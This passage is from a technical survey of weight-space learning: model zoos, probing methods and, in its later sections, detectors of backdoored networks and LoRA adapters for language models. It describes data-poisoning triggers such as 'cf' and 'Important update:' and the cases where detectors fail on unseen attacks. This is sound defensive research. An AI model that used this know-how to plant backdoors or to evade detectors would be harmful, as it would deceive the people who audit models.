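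Fine-tuned networks stay close to the network they started from. Among the better-performing networks in this zoo, the average distance between a fine-tuned network's weights and its parent's was 325, while two different parents were 2,753 apart on average. Networks fine-tuned with plain gradient descent had moved only 3.2 from their parents. To test whether a meta-model can read descendants of an unfamiliar parent, the split therefore has to keep each family (a parent and all its descendants) together, not just each run. With ten families, a 15% test set would contain only one or two.

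*A Model Zoo on Phase Transitions in Neural Networks* covers a wider range of networks. Its 12 zoos contain about 2,500 networks, with 11,000 to 900 million weights each, and more than 60,000 checkpoints. Ten of the zoos hold ResNets and vision transformers trained on four image datasets. The other two hold 264 language models with the GPT-2 architecture and 420 small networks trained to solve an equation from physics.

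The researchers wanted networks that differ in kind as well as in accuracy, so they varied the amount of training data relative to network size and the noisiness of training. Earlier work had found that networks fall into five phases as these two quantities change. Networks generalise well in one phase, overfit in another, and are too small, undertrained or both in the remaining three.

Labelling a network with its phase takes more work than measuring its accuracy. It requires measuring the training loss and its sharpness, which is how steeply the loss rises when the trained weights change. It also requires comparing the network with others trained from different seeds, both by measuring how similar their outputs are and by fitting a curve between their weights to look for a path along which the loss stays low.

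### More networks or more variety

In *The Impact of Model Zoo Size and Composition on Weight Space Learning*, Falk, Schürholt and Borth (2025) used SANE to study whether a limited budget should go towards training more networks of one kind or training several kinds. They first had to change SANE's reconstruction loss, which relied on standardising each layer across a whole zoo. Their version standardises each token separately, so SANE can learn from networks trained on different image sets.

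The training collections contained 50 to 300 ResNet-18s from one, two or three zoos. SANE then generated new networks, and the table gives their average accuracy, without further training, on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and three image sets that none of the listed training networks had learned from: Tiny ImageNet, SVHN and EuroSAT (satellite pictures). The experiments did not test how well the embeddings revealed properties.

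| Networks used to train SANE | Average over five image sets | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| 100 trained on CIFAR-10 | 23.3% | 8.5% |
| 100 trained on CIFAR-100 | 16.4% | 4.8% |
| 200 trained on CIFAR-10 | 43.2% | 14.7% |
| 200 trained on CIFAR-100 | 43.0% | 24.8% |
| 100 of each | 49.5% | 27.2% |

Number and variety both helped, but number made the larger difference here. Doubling the CIFAR-10 networks from 100 to 200 raised the average by about 20 points. Using 100 of each kind instead raised it by another 6. The study emphasises the benefit of variety, but its largest gains come from comparing 200 mixed networks with 100 of a single kind, so they reflect both number and variety.

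With few networks, spreading them over several sources gave worse results on the more complex image sets. As the zoos grew, results from single-source training stopped improving sooner, so variety became more useful. Single-source training also worked better on new tasks with a similar number of classes. SANE did better on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, after training on CIFAR-100 networks than after training on CIFAR-10 networks, while the reverse was true for SVHN and EuroSAT, which have ten each.

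Training on a more varied set of networks made almost no difference for small CNNs. The average was 73.3% with 200 MNIST and 200 SVHN networks, compared with 72.9% with the 200 SVHN networks alone.

The procedure also used some information about the image sets that were absent from SANE's training. To generate networks for an image set, Falk and colleagues started from the embeddings of five networks already trained on it, generated 200 candidates, and kept the ten that did best on validation images. The results therefore support mixing sources for generating weights, but they are only indirect evidence about reading properties. Each autoencoder was also trained on only one architecture, so the study doesn't show whether mixing architectures would help.

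### Matching weights to training data

*WeightCLIP* (Asefaw, Tzevelekakis and colleagues, 2026) added information about each network's training data to the autoencoder's training. Reconstruction and contrast do not specify which differences between networks matter to people, and training data is one such difference. The method is named after CLIP, a model that learns to match pictures with their captions, and it uses a network's training data in place of the caption.

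The method combines SANE's autoencoder with a second encoder, which turns a small set of images into a single vector that doesn't depend on their order. A contrastive loss trains both encoders to make the embedding of each weight token more similar to the vector for the network's own training data than to the vectors for other image sets. It also trains them to make each image set's vector more similar to the token embeddings of the network trained on that data than to those of other networks. The autoencoder must still be able to rebuild the weights.

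The main zoo holds 10,000 checkpoints of a CNN with about 11,000 weights, each trained on one of 20 image sets, whose subjects range from breast tissue to Lego bricks. To test the embeddings, Asefaw and colleagues averaged each network's token embeddings and guessed which image set it was trained on from the networks with the most similar averages. The guesses were correct for 98% of networks, compared with 77% when the autoencoder was trained without the matching loss.

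WeightCLIP was also tested on the reverse task, finding a network trained on a given image set. It encoded some images from the set and looked for the network with the most similar embedding. The first result was correct for 95% of queries, compared with 10% without the matching loss. TANS, an earlier method that describes networks by their responses to random noise images, scored 90%.

For image sets not used in training, there is no correct network to retrieve, so the researchers measured the retrieved network's accuracy. Across six such sets, ResNet-18s retrieved by WeightCLIP classified 26.3% of images correctly, about the same as the 25.8% for TANS. After one pass of training on the new images, accuracy rose to 55.6% for WeightCLIP and 43.2% for TANS. A version of WeightCLIP that adjusted only the image encoder reached 53.9%, so most of its advantage over TANS did not depend on adjusting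 the weight embeddings.

The 98% figure is less impressive given that WeightCLIP learned from the names of the 20 image sets and the 77% baseline did not. A fairer comparison would be with a meta-model trained directly to identify the image set, or with a classifier using per-layer statistics. The number of outputs may also help identify the image set, since the sets have different numbers of classes. It can't be the only clue, however, because simple classifiers could identify the image set from windows throughout the ResNet-18s.

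The number of independent networks in the test is also unclear. The paper's main text describes 100 training runs per image set, with five checkpoints from each, taken after passes 41 to 45. The appendix describes the same collection as 500 independently trained networks per image set. If the main text is right and the training-test split did not keep each run's checkpoints together, many test networks had near-copies in the training set, and the 98% partly measures how well WeightCLIP recognises runs it was trained on.

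## Probing a network instead of reading all its weights

Probing describes a target network by its responses to a small set of inputs, the probes, instead of by its weights. The same k probes go through every target network f, and a classifier C predicts the property from the responses:

ŷ = C(f(p₁), f(p₂), …, f(pₖ)).

Training usually adjusts the probes along with the classifier. If the targets sort images into ten classes, each probe is an image and each response is ten class scores, so 128 probes give 1,280 numbers however many weights a target has. *Deep Linear Probe Generators for Weight Space Learning* (Kahana, Horwitz and colleagues, 2024) compares reading weights to studying the code of an unknown computer program, and probing to running the program and watching what it does.

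Take a network with three inputs, two hidden relu neurons and one output, with no biases. The matrix X of input weights has rows (1, 2, 0) and (3, −1, 1), and the output weights are 1 and 2. For the probe u = (1, 1, 0), the hidden neurons respond with

Xu = (1 + 2, 3 − 1) = (3, 2),

and the output is 1·3 + 2·2 = 7. Swapping the hidden neurons swaps the rows of X and the two output weights. The hidden responses become (2, 3), but the output is 2·2 + 1·3 = 7 again. The classifier sees only the 7, so it can be an ordinary network with no equivariant layers.

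However, the inputs and outputs must mean the same thing in every target. Public image classifiers often have different classes, or the same classes in a different order. *Can this Model Also Recognize Dogs?* (2025) handles this by describing each output separately, using its responses to a fixed set of photographs. Outputs for the same concept tend to respond similarly across models, so someone can search a repository for models that recognise dogs without knowing which output represents dogs.

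### Learned probes compared with graphs

Kahana and colleagues began with the simplest form of probing, in which training adjusts the values of each probe directly. This method did about as well as the graph transformer of Kofinas and colleagues, but the learned probes were no better than random ones. For INRs of Fashion MNIST images, 128 learned probes gave an accuracy of 80.8%, while 128 random points gave 85.6%. The learned probes apparently overfit the training networks.

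The remedy, ProbeGen, restricts what the probes can look like. Each probe has its own short code zᵢ, and a shared generator G turns the codes into probes, pᵢ = G(zᵢ). For image classifiers, G is a stack of convolutional layers with no activation functions between them, so it can compute only linear functions. The convolutions encourage local structure in the images. Adding activation functions to the generator increased overfitting and lowered accuracy.

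The table compares the methods on INR classification, scored by accuracy, and on predicting the accuracy of CNNs trained on CIFAR-10, scored by Kendall's tau.

| Method | MNIST INRs | Fashion MNIST INRs | Small CNN Zoo | CNN Wild Park |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph transformer | 92.3% | 72.7% | 0.935 | 0.817 |
| Graph transformer with 128 probes | 97.6% | 74.5% | 0.938 | 0.885 |
| 128 directly learned probes | 95.5% | 80.8% | 0.936 | 0.889 |
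| ProbeGen, 128 probes | 98.4% | 87.7% | 0.957 | 0.932 |

ProbeGen also needed much less computation than the graph transformer with probes. On batches of 64 networks, ProbeGen took 3.41 billion operations for the CNNs and 0.02 billion for the INRs, while the graph transformer took 94.56 billion and 63.40 billion. The savings in running time may be smaller than these counts suggest. When Sarangi and colleagues timed several methods on 55,000 INRs, ProbeGen took 109 seconds, a DWSNet took 175 and an ordinary network on the flattened weights took 103, but they did not time the graph transformer.

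The INR scores are weak evidence of how well a method reads weights, because passing a probe through an INR samples one point of the picture it stores. The classifier therefore receives up to 128 samples of a 784-pixel picture. When Kahana and colleagues plotted ProbeGen's samples, the digits were easy to recognise.

On the Wild Park, much of the signal came from the targets' confidence. Accurate networks made more confident predictions on the probes, even though the probes don't resemble anything recognizable. A classifier that received only the entropy of each response, which measures how evenly the predicted probabilities are spread, reached a tau of 0.877, slightly above the best score from weights alone (0.874).

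Whole-network probing lacks one advantage of reading weights, which is not having to run the target. Learning the probes takes even more resources, because training passes gradients back through several target networks at once. Kahana and colleagues estimate that this takes resources comparable to training the targets, and they did not attempt it for models as large as Stable Diffusion, an image generator. Once the probes are fixed, though, ProbeGen needs only the target's outputs, so it can be used on a model whose weights are secret.

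### Model trees and public repositories

Horwitz and colleagues wanted to describe models from public repositories, which are larger than the networks in most zoos and often poorly documented. They relied on the fact that most people who publish a model have fine-tuned an existing one. A model tree consists of an original model, called the root, and all the models fine-tuned from it, directly or indirectly. Two models with the same architecture can belong to different trees if their roots were trained separately.

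When the Hugging Face hub had about 800,000 models, roughly 250,000 of them had a record of the model they came from. Half of those belonged to 20 family trees, and over 70% belonged to the 196 trees with at least 100 members. These figures exclude the remaining models, whose ancestry was not recorded.

Networks trained from different random initial weights differ in ways unrelated to their training data, such as the order of their neurons. Networks fine-tuned from the same network start with identical weights, so they differ only because of the fine-tuning.

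Horwitz and colleagues tested how much a shared starting point matters, using two groups of 500 small ResNets. Each network learned to distinguish 25 classes drawn at random from a pool of 50, and a linear meta-model predicted which classes it had learned. In one group, every network started from its own random weights. In the other, all started from the same network, which had been trained for one pass through images of 25 unrelated classes. The meta-model was right 84.4% of the time in the group with the shared start and 50.2% in the other, about the 50% expected from guessing.

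Adding networks from other trees to the training set lowered the meta-model's accuracy. With 350 training networks from one tree, accuracy on that tree was 84.4%. Adding 350 more from a second tree lowered it to 75.2%, and using four trees lowered it to 72.4%. Horwitz and colleagues therefore train a separate meta-model for each tree and assign each new model to the tree whose average weights are closest to its own.

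Other researchers have used a repository as training data without sorting it into trees. Falk, Schürholt and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Model Representations Using Publicly Available Model Hubs*, searched Hugging Face for four kinds of vision model and found 22,055. They discarded models that had missing weights, would not load or required running the uploader's code, and stopped when they had 2,000 for training and 200 for validation. Together, the training models contain 171 billion weights. The names of 31.4% did not indicate the architecture, and about half came with no information about their training data.

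With so few labels, an autoencoder was the natural choice, and Falk and colleagues adapted one called SANE to accept any mixture of architectures. The adapted version often generated better weights than autoencoders trained on purpose-built model zoos. However, most of the experiments tested generating weights rather than predicting properties.

### Probing a single weight matrix

Horwitz and colleagues' own method, ProbeX, avoids running the target. It takes one weight matrix X from inside the network and multiplies it by learned probes u₁, …, uᵣ. The prediction is

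ŷ = T · Σₗ Mₗ · relu(VᵀXuₗ).

Here V shortens each response Xuₗ, Mₗ is a small matrix specific to probe l, and T turns the sum into the answer. All of them are learned.

A linear classifier on X would need a coefficient for every weight for each possible answer, or about 1.4 billion coefficients for the largest task in the study. Without the relu, ProbeX computes a compressed version of that classifier. ProbeX has around 2.3 million parameters and trains in under ten minutes on a small GPU, but finding the most informative layer requires a separate training run for each layer.

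Probing a single matrix does not remove permutation symmetry. In the example, swapping the hidden neurons changes Xu from (3, 2) to (2, 3), and ProbeX would treat these as different. ProbeX can still work within a tree because fine-tuning rarely moves the weights far enough to change which neuron does what.

To test ProbeX, Horwitz and colleagues built a collection called Model Jungle, which includes 1,000 classifiers fine-tuned from each of four pretrained models. One of the four is a ResNet-101, and the others are vision transformers that share an architecture but were pretrained differently (one with labels, one with MAE and one with DINO). Each classifier was trained on 50 of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100. The meta-model had to predict, for each of the 100 classes, whether the classifier had been trained on it, so random guessing would be right half the time.

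| Meta-model | ResNet-101 | Transformer trained with labels | MAE | DINO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistics of the weights | 63.1% | 52.2% | 50.2% | 51.1% |
| Linear classifier on one layer | 71.3% | 66.3% | 66.6% | 61.4% |
| ProbeX | 84.2% | 88.5% | 76.5% | 70.5% |

Simple statistics of the weights, which predict accuracy well, scored near chance on the transformers. Each class supplied only 2% of a model's fine-tuning data, so it presumably had little effect on the weights' overall distribution. The graph transformer also scored near chance, even when Horwitz and colleagues cut it down to read a single layer.

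### Matching weights to text

Model Jungle also contains 10,000 versions of Stable Diffusion, each fine-tuned on five to ten photographs of one kind of object. The fine-tuning is stored as a LoRA adapter, and ProbeX probes the product of the adapter's two thin matrices. ProbeX was trained to turn a model's weights into a vector close to CLIP's embedding of the object's name. To identify a new model's object, one embeds a list of candidate names with CLIP and picks the name closest to the model's vector. The list can include objects that none of the models in the training set had learned.

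In the first half of the collection, which covers 200 classes (mostly animals) with 25 models each, ProbeX named the right class for 97.3% of new models of familiar classes. For 30 classes held out of training, it picked the right name out of 30 for 89.8% of models. The second half has 1,000 classes with only five models each, and there the scores fell to 29.6% on familiar classes and 50.5% on 150 held-out ones. (The held-out score is higher partly because there are fewer names to choose from.)

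Stable Diffusion was trained with CLIP's text encoder, which may make the matching easier. Accuracy on the 30 held-out classes dropped from 89.8% to 56.4% when BLIP2 was used instead of CLIP to embed the class names. In early experiments on the image classifiers, matching to text worked for familiar classes but not for new ones. Horwitz and colleagues suspect that the matching depends on the layers through which Stable Diffusion's text input affects the image.

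### What a probe cannot see

A probe shows only how a matrix acts in one direction. For example, if Z has rows (1, −1, 4) and (0, 0, 7), then Zu = 0 for the probe u = (1, 1, 0). X and X + Z therefore give the same response, (3, 2), although X + Z has rows (2, 1, 4) and (3, −1, 8). More probes distinguish more matrices, but rarely all of them. If a matrix has 1,280 columns, 128 probes span at most a tenth of its input dimensions.

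*What Linear Probes Miss* (Heo, Seo and Yoo, 2026) adds three more ways to probe the matrix. One probes its transpose, as Xᵀv. The other two probe XXᵀ and XᵀX, whose entries measure how similar the rows or columns of X are. These added probes can distinguish matrices that give the same responses to an ordinary probe. In the example, XᵀXu is (9, 4, 2), but the same calculation for X + Z gives (12, 1, 28). The method, MVProbe, still misses some differences, because four sets of 128 responses contain fewer numbers than a 1,280 × 1,280 matrix.

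MVProbe made the largest difference on the 1,000-class Stable Diffusion models. Heo and colleagues measured 97.9% on familiar classes, compared with 35.8% when they reran ProbeX, so the weights contained information that ProbeX had missed. On the ResNets, MVProbe reached 92.2%, against 87.2% for ProbeX with four times its usual number of probes. But MVProbe also standardises the responses and processes them differently, and it still scored 90.4% with only the ordinary Xu view. More than half of the improvement on ResNets therefore came from something other than the new views. On MAE and DINO, the new views accounted for most of the improvement.

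### Subtracting a reference first

Every member of a tree has weights W = W₀ + Δ, where W₀ is the root's weights and Δ is the change made by fine-tuning. The response to a probe u is Wu = W₀u + Δu, and the first term is the same for the whole tree. *The Reference Matters* proposes displacement probing, which subtracts a reference matrix from W before applying the probes. For WWᵀ and WᵀW, it subtracts the corresponding products of the reference. The table gives accuracy at identifying training classes in Model Jungle, using MVProbe's four views throughout.

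| Subtracted before probing | ResNet-101 | Transformer trained with labels | MAE | DINO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (MVProbe) | 91.1% | 92.4% | 81.2% | 77.9% |
| A random matrix | 91.2% | 92.3% | 82.5% | 76.8% |
| The root | 96.8% | 95.9% | 83.8% | 77.9% |
| The average of the training models | 95.4% | 95.5% | 84.8% | 77.8% |
| A learned reference | 97.3% | 96.5% | 85.2% | 79.1% |

Subtracting a known matrix gives the meta-model no new information. For an ordinary probe, it only shifts every response by the same amount. The meta-model could in principle learn this shift itself, but in practice it did not. When the researchers gave it a learnable shift that started at zero, accuracy on the ResNets stayed at 91.1%. Subtraction seems to help because small differences between models are easier to learn from once the large part they share is gone. On the ResNets, six probes with a learned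 reference were as accurate as 128 without one.

The learned reference starts from the average of a tree's training models, so the method doesn't need the root, but it does require knowing which models belong to the same tree. For the three transformer trees, a standard clustering algorithm sorted all 2,988 models correctly from the weights of one layer. Sorting mistakes would lower accuracy, which fell by 2.3 to 2.6 points when the researchers replaced 5% of each tree's training models with models from other trees.

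Subtraction also makes different trees more alike. Sharing most of the meta-model among the four trees lowered average accuracy by 2.8 points with raw weights but by 1.4 with learned references. Each tree still needed its own probes and reference, learned from its own labelled models, so the meta-model cannot read a model from a new tree until someone has trained those parts. The experiments were also limited to vision models of moderate size. The gain from a learned reference was small for LoRA adapters, which already exclude the root because they store only the change from it.

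### How many probes are enough

Sarangi and colleagues proved that, for a large class of networks, a finite number of responses can determine a network's output on all of its infinitely many inputs. The result applies to analytic networks, whose output can be written as a convergent power series in both the inputs and the weights around any point. Networks built with tanh, sigmoid or sine are analytic. If such a network has q weights, then for almost any choice of 2q + 1 probes, two networks of that architecture that agree on all the probes agree on every input.

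The number 2q + 1 comes from counting dimensions. Each network has q weights, so the set of all pairs that compute different functions has at most 2q dimensions. Each random probe keeps only the pairs that agree on it, which lowers the dimension of the remaining set by at least one. After 2q + 1 probes, no pairs remain.

It follows that 2q + 1 responses are enough for some classifier to predict any continuous property of the function to any desired accuracy, if inputs and weights stay within bounded ranges. Accuracy on a fixed test set is not strictly continuous, because it jumps when a prediction changes class. Facts about how a network was trained are not properties of its function unless they can be recovered from that function.

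Recording the hidden layers' responses too, as HiddenProbe does, reduces the number of probes needed. For almost all weight settings of a plain layered network, that number is one more than the width of the widest layer. This result also requires an activation function that never gives the same output for two different inputs, which rules out sine.

Neither result covers relu. For any finite set of probes, three relu neurons can form a narrow spike that fits between two of them and is zero everywhere else:

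relu(x − a) − 2·relu(x − b) + relu(x − c), with b halfway between a and c.

A network with such a spike gives the same responses as one that always outputs zero. Sarangi and colleagues prove a weaker guarantee for ReLU networks. If two networks agree on all of a large enough set of random probes, their outputs are very likely to be close on average over inputs drawn the same way. They can still differ greatly on rare inputs, such as those that would trigger a backdoor.

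The theorems also don't establish how many target networks a meta-model must learn from, or whether training will find the right classifier. Two different functions may give responses so similar that no practical classifier could separate them. The theorems also use far more probes than are used in practice. The MNIST INRs have 1,185 weights, so the first theorem gives a count of 2,371 probes, three times the number of pixels in the original picture. ProbeGen reached 98.4% accuracy with 128 probes, presumably because telling ten digits apart takes much less information than reconstructing the whole function.

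## Detecting backdoors from weights

A backdoor detector has to judge, without knowing the trigger, whether a trained network contains a backdoor. *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* (2024) considers two kinds of method. One, trigger inversion, searches for a pattern that makes the network misclassify ordinary examples. The other trains many clean and backdoored networks, then trains a classifier to tell them apart.

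Researchers usually make the backdoored networks by poisoning their training data. They add a trigger to some of the examples and relabel those examples as a class of their choice. Each network learns its normal task and also learns to output that class whenever the trigger appears.

### Detectors that use learned queries

Two early detectors used probing instead of reading weights. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis*, introduced Meta Neural Trojan Detection, or MNTD ("Trojan" is another word for a backdoor). For each task, they trained 2,048 clean networks and 2,048 backdoored ones. Each backdoored network had its own randomly drawn trigger, applied to an input x by the formula

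x′ = (1 − m)·x + m·((1 − α)·t + α·x).

Here m is 1 where the trigger covers the input and 0 elsewhere, t is the trigger's pattern and α is its transparency. For example, if a trigger pixel of brightness 1 covers an image pixel of brightness 0.2 and α is 0.5, the result is 0.6.

MNTD passes ten learned inputs through the target network, and a small two-layer network classifies the outputs. Its average AUROC was over 0.97 across nine tests on images, speech, electricity records and film reviews. When Xu and colleagues trained the detector on clean networks alone, its AUROC ranged from below 0.5 to almost 1 depending on the task, so including backdoored networks in the training set was important.

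They also tested MNTD on networks that differed from the training networks in various ways:

| Difference from the training networks | AUROC |
|---|---|
| New trigger shapes, MNIST | 0.97–1.00 |
| New trigger shapes, CIFAR-10 | 0.89–0.98 |
| Trigger moves every class to the next one, instead of all to one class | 0.99–1.00 |
| New method of planting the backdoor | 0.93–1.00 |
| New architecture (classifiers of cats and dogs) | 0.81–0.90 |

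Kolouri, Saha and colleagues (2019) used a similar method in *Universal Litmus Patterns*. They trained between 1,000 and 2,000 networks for each dataset and network design, half of them backdoored, and learned up to ten input images to feed them. They used ten triggers for the training networks and ten different ones for the test networks. With ten learned images, the AUROC was 1.00 for MNIST and CIFAR-10, 0.90 and 0.96 for two designs of traffic-sign classifier, and 0.92 for Tiny ImageNet.

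Using ten images of random noise as probes gave an AUROC of 0.86 on MNIST but only 0.54 to 0.59 on the other image sets. Learning the probes therefore mattered much more here than in Kahana and colleagues' experiments with INRs, where directly learned probes were no better than random ones. Kolouri and colleagues suggest that each learned image comes to contain many possible triggers, so a backdoored network is likely to react to part of it. Trigger size also mattered. A detector trained on 7 × 7 pixel triggers had an AUROC of 0.83 on 5 × 5 triggers, and one trained on 5 × 5 triggers had an AUROC of 0.80 on 7 × 7 triggers.

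Both methods require a large collection of trained networks for each task. *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (2020) notes that a detector built for CIFAR-10 networks cannot check MNIST networks. Xu and colleagues needed about 14 hours to prepare a detector for MNIST, although the detector could then check a network in under three milliseconds.

In *Detecting Backdoors with Meta-Models* (2023), Langosco and colleagues gave their meta-model the weights of image classifiers directly as input, so it did not have to run the classifiers on any queries.

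### A linear rule for weights

Huster, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification*, asked whether a weighted sum of a network's weights is enough to reveal a backdoor. They fitted a separate rule for each architecture, as follows:

1. If the networks were all fine-tuned from one starting network, subtract its weights.
2. Divide each block of weights, such as one layer's matrix, by its standard deviation.
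3. Keep the 25 blocks that best separate clean networks from backdoored ones.
4. From those blocks, keep the 1,000 individual weights that are most informative on their own.
5. Fit a logistic regression, which multiplies each of these weights by a coefficient, adds the results and converts the sum to a probability.

Huster and colleagues entered this rule in several rounds of TrojAI, a US government programme that runs backdoor detection challenges. They used the same method throughout, while the other entrants usually tailored theirs to each round.

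| Round | Task of the networks | Training networks | AUROC, linear rule | AUROC, best other entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Object detection | 144 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| 11 | Image recognition | 288 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| 13 | Object detection | 121 | 0.52 | 0.93 |
| 14 | Reinforcement learning | 238 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 15 | Question answering | 120 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| 16 | Reinforcement learning | 222 | 0.89 | 1.00 |

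In round 13, the test networks came from a different distribution than the training networks and had different triggers. The linear rule did no better than guessing, and the only method with an AUROC above 0.8 used a form of trigger inversion. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) gives an AUROC of 0.76 for permutation-symmetric networks on this round, but their input, unlike the linear rule's, included statistics on how the target misclassified triggered images.

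The rule compares the weight at a given position across networks, which makes sense when all the networks start from the same weights. For networks trained from different random weights, Huster and colleagues sorted the values in each block from smallest to largest. This removes the effect of neuron order, but it also discards which neurons connect to which. On networks from a 2022 competition, sorting raised the AUROC from 0.54 to 0.87 for MNIST classifiers, from 0.71 to 1.00 for CIFAR-10 classifiers and from 0.44 to 0.90 for vision transformers trained on traffic signs. The reinforcement learning networks in TrojAI also started from random weights, but the rule did about as well on them without sorting.

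A linear rule that uses sorted weights cannot follow a computation through the network, so where it detects backdoors, they must have changed the overall distribution of the weights. A graph meta-model that scores well on the same networks may be using that change too, so its score would not show that it had found the backdoor's mechanism. The linear rule is therefore a necessary baseline for more elaborate detectors, including Kabra and colleagues' readers of very small transformers and any general-purpose language model asked to pick out poisoned networks.

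Elaborate meta-models may still be useful despite the linear rule's success. The rule learns whatever distinguishes the two groups in a particular collection, and round 13 shows that this may not carry over to another. The rule did better in a milder test, where only the trigger changed. Huster and colleagues trained 400 networks on Fashion MNIST with two kinds of trigger, fitted the rule to one kind and tested it on the other. With sorting, the AUROC was 0.83 to 1.00.

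The rule also generally needs about 50 example networks per architecture. In an earlier TrojAI round with about 23 networks per rule, many of the rules did poorly. After Huster and colleagues added more training networks, the average AUROC was still only 0.77. For question answering, the hardest task in that round, detection was worse on the larger language models, perhaps because a network with spare capacity can learn a backdoor while disturbing its other weights less.

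### Detecting backdoors in adapters

Many people customise a language model by downloading a LoRA adapter. For each weight matrix it changes, the adapter contains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product BA is added to that weight matrix. If the adapter contains a backdoor, so does the customised model.

Sun, Cong and colleagues (2024), in *PEFTGuard*, built a collection of 13,300 clean and backdoored adapters called PADBench. Most of its adapters are ordinary LoRA adapters, but some use variants such as AdaLoRA, which adjusts the rank of each update (the number of independent directions in it) during training. For a news dataset called AG News, the backdoors come from four attacks:

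- RIPPLES, whose trigger is a rare word such as "cf"
- InsertSent, whose trigger is a fixed sentence
- Syntactic, whose trigger is a particular sentence structure
- StyleBkd, whose trigger is text in a biblical style

The detector, PEFTGuard, computes the product BA for the query and value matrices in every attention layer and stacks the results. For Llama-2-7B, which has 32 layers, this gives 64 matrices of 4,096 × 4,096, or about 1.07 billion numbers. A convolutional layer compresses them and a fully connected network classifies the result. When the attack was the same in training and testing, the AUROC was between 0.984 and 1.000 on every dataset. In one test, training on only 100 adapters gave 97% accuracy.

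PEFTGuard also outperformed MNTD's learned queries on an instruction-following model, with an AUROC of 1.00 compared with 0.51 for MNTD. However, PEFTGuard needs a new classifier whenever the adapter's matrices have a different size, as they do for most other language models.

In *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) reduced the input to 20 numbers by computing five statistics for each of the four attention matrices in one layer. Four of the statistics describe the singular values of the update BA, which measure how strongly it acts in different directions. A backdoor links a trigger to a response, so they expected it to concentrate the update in a few directions.

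For example, singular values of 8, 1 and 1 have the same sum as 4, 3 and 3, but the largest value makes up 80% of the sum in the first set and 40% in the second. The entropy, −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, where pᵢ is each value's share of the sum, is 0.64 for the first, more concentrated update and 1.09 for the second.

Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues fitted a separate logistic regression on the 20 numbers for each of three language models, using 400 clean and 100 backdoored adapters. Each detector classified all 100 test adapters correctly. The backdoored test adapters had the same two triggers as the training adapters, the token "cf" and the phrase "Important update:", so the scores do not show whether the detectors would recognise any other backdoor.

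The most useful statistic differed between the three models, and the two statistics that measure the size of the update were the weakest. But *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) found that simple measures of the size of the update BA perfectly separated clean and backdoored adapters in its own collection. Which statistic best reveals a backdoor evidently depends on how the adapters were made.

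### Known attacks and unseen ones

In *Z-PEFT*, Pitzalis, Shenaj and colleagues (2026) tested how much worse detection gets when the attack is new. The Z-PEFT detector describes the singular values of BA with 16 numbers, including the eight largest values, their entropy and the share of the largest. It does this separately for the query update, the value update and the sum of the two, in every attention head of every layer. Llama-2-7B has 32 layers with 32 heads each, so this gives 32 × 32 × 3 × 16 = 49,152 numbers, about 22,000 times fewer than PEFTGuard uses. A logistic regression classifies the adapter from these numbers.

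Z-PEFT was trained on a mixture of datasets, attacks and types of adapter. Its overall AUROC was 0.9986 on new adapters of the kinds it had been trained on. Further tests left out one kind at a time. The "Alpaca" attack in the table uses a single odd word as a trigger to make a model produce toxic text.

| Test adapters | AUROC, kind included in training | AUROC, kind left out |
|---|---|---|
| StyleBkd, AG News | 1.000 | 0.998 |
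| RIPPLES, AG News | 0.999 | 0.941 |
| InsertSent, AG News | 0.983 | 0.936 |
| Syntactic, AG News | 0.987 | 0.878 |
| Alpaca | 1.000 | 0.635 |
| AdaLoRA | 1.000 | 0.263 |

Scores on known attacks barely predict these differences. Detection of the Alpaca attack was perfect when the training set included similar adapters, but only somewhat better than guessing when it did not. Detection dropped even though the training set included another attack built from the same instruction data, whose trigger was a sentence containing "Manchester United".

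An AUROC of 0.263 means that Z-PEFT usually scored clean AdaLoRA adapters as more suspicious than backdoored ones. Sun and colleagues found a more extreme reversal when they trained PEFTGuard on LoRA adapters and tested it on AdaLoRA. The AUROC was 0.000, so PEFTGuard separated the two groups perfectly but scored every clean adapter as more suspicious than every backdoored one. Both detectors did better on unseen ranks, where PEFTGuard's AUROC was at least 0.995. Z-PEFT's was at least 0.96 after training on a single attack at other ranks, but only 0.887 for that attack at rank 256 after training on the mixed collection.

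The statistics Z-PEFT uses help to explain the uneven transfer. Pitzalis and colleagues measured how much each one contributed to the detector's decisions. For RIPPLES, the most important statistics described how concentrated and sharply peaked the singular values were, while for AdaLoRA the most important was a measure of the update's effective rank. They concluded that the detector combines several signals instead of relying on one universal sign of a backdoor.

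Pitzalis and colleagues also compared Z-PEFT with earlier detectors on AG News, training on three attacks and testing on the fourth. The average AUROC was 0.943 for Z-PEFT, 0.840 for PEFTGuard and 0.468 for the method of Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues. The comparison is less favourable to Z-PEFT than it looks, because PEFTGuard was limited to 24 hours of training, enough for almost three passes through the training adapters. In their own version of this test, Sun and colleagues added a contrastive loss and averaged the weights of three trained classifiers, and their four scores average about 0.96. Z-PEFT has a clearer advantage in computation, since its whole training procedure took 31 minutes.

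Pitzalis and colleagues tested only an earlier version of the method, by Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues, that used five statistics instead of 20. It did poorly even on attacks it had been trained on, with an AUROC of 0.45 for RIPPLES and 0.41 for Syntactic, so unfamiliar attacks do not explain its failure. Its statistics came from a single layer and combined the attention matrices, which may have hidden the relevant differences.

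A detector with a good AUROC on an unseen attack may still be unusable, because someone has to choose the score above which to reject an adapter. Sun and colleagues trained PEFTGuard on one AG News attack at a time and tested it on each of the other three. The AUROC was between 0.66 and 0.99, but in 11 of the 12 cases the accuracy was only 50% to 64%. The detector often scored backdoored adapters higher than clean ones but put nearly all adapters of both kinds on the same side of its threshold. Pitzalis and colleagues avoided this problem by setting the threshold from the true number of backdoored adapters in the test set, which a real user would not know. They acknowledge that their accuracy figures therefore measure how well the scores separate the two groups. The figures do not show how the detector would perform in use. They also did not test the detector against attackers who try to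 evade it.

### Detection without a collection of backdoored models

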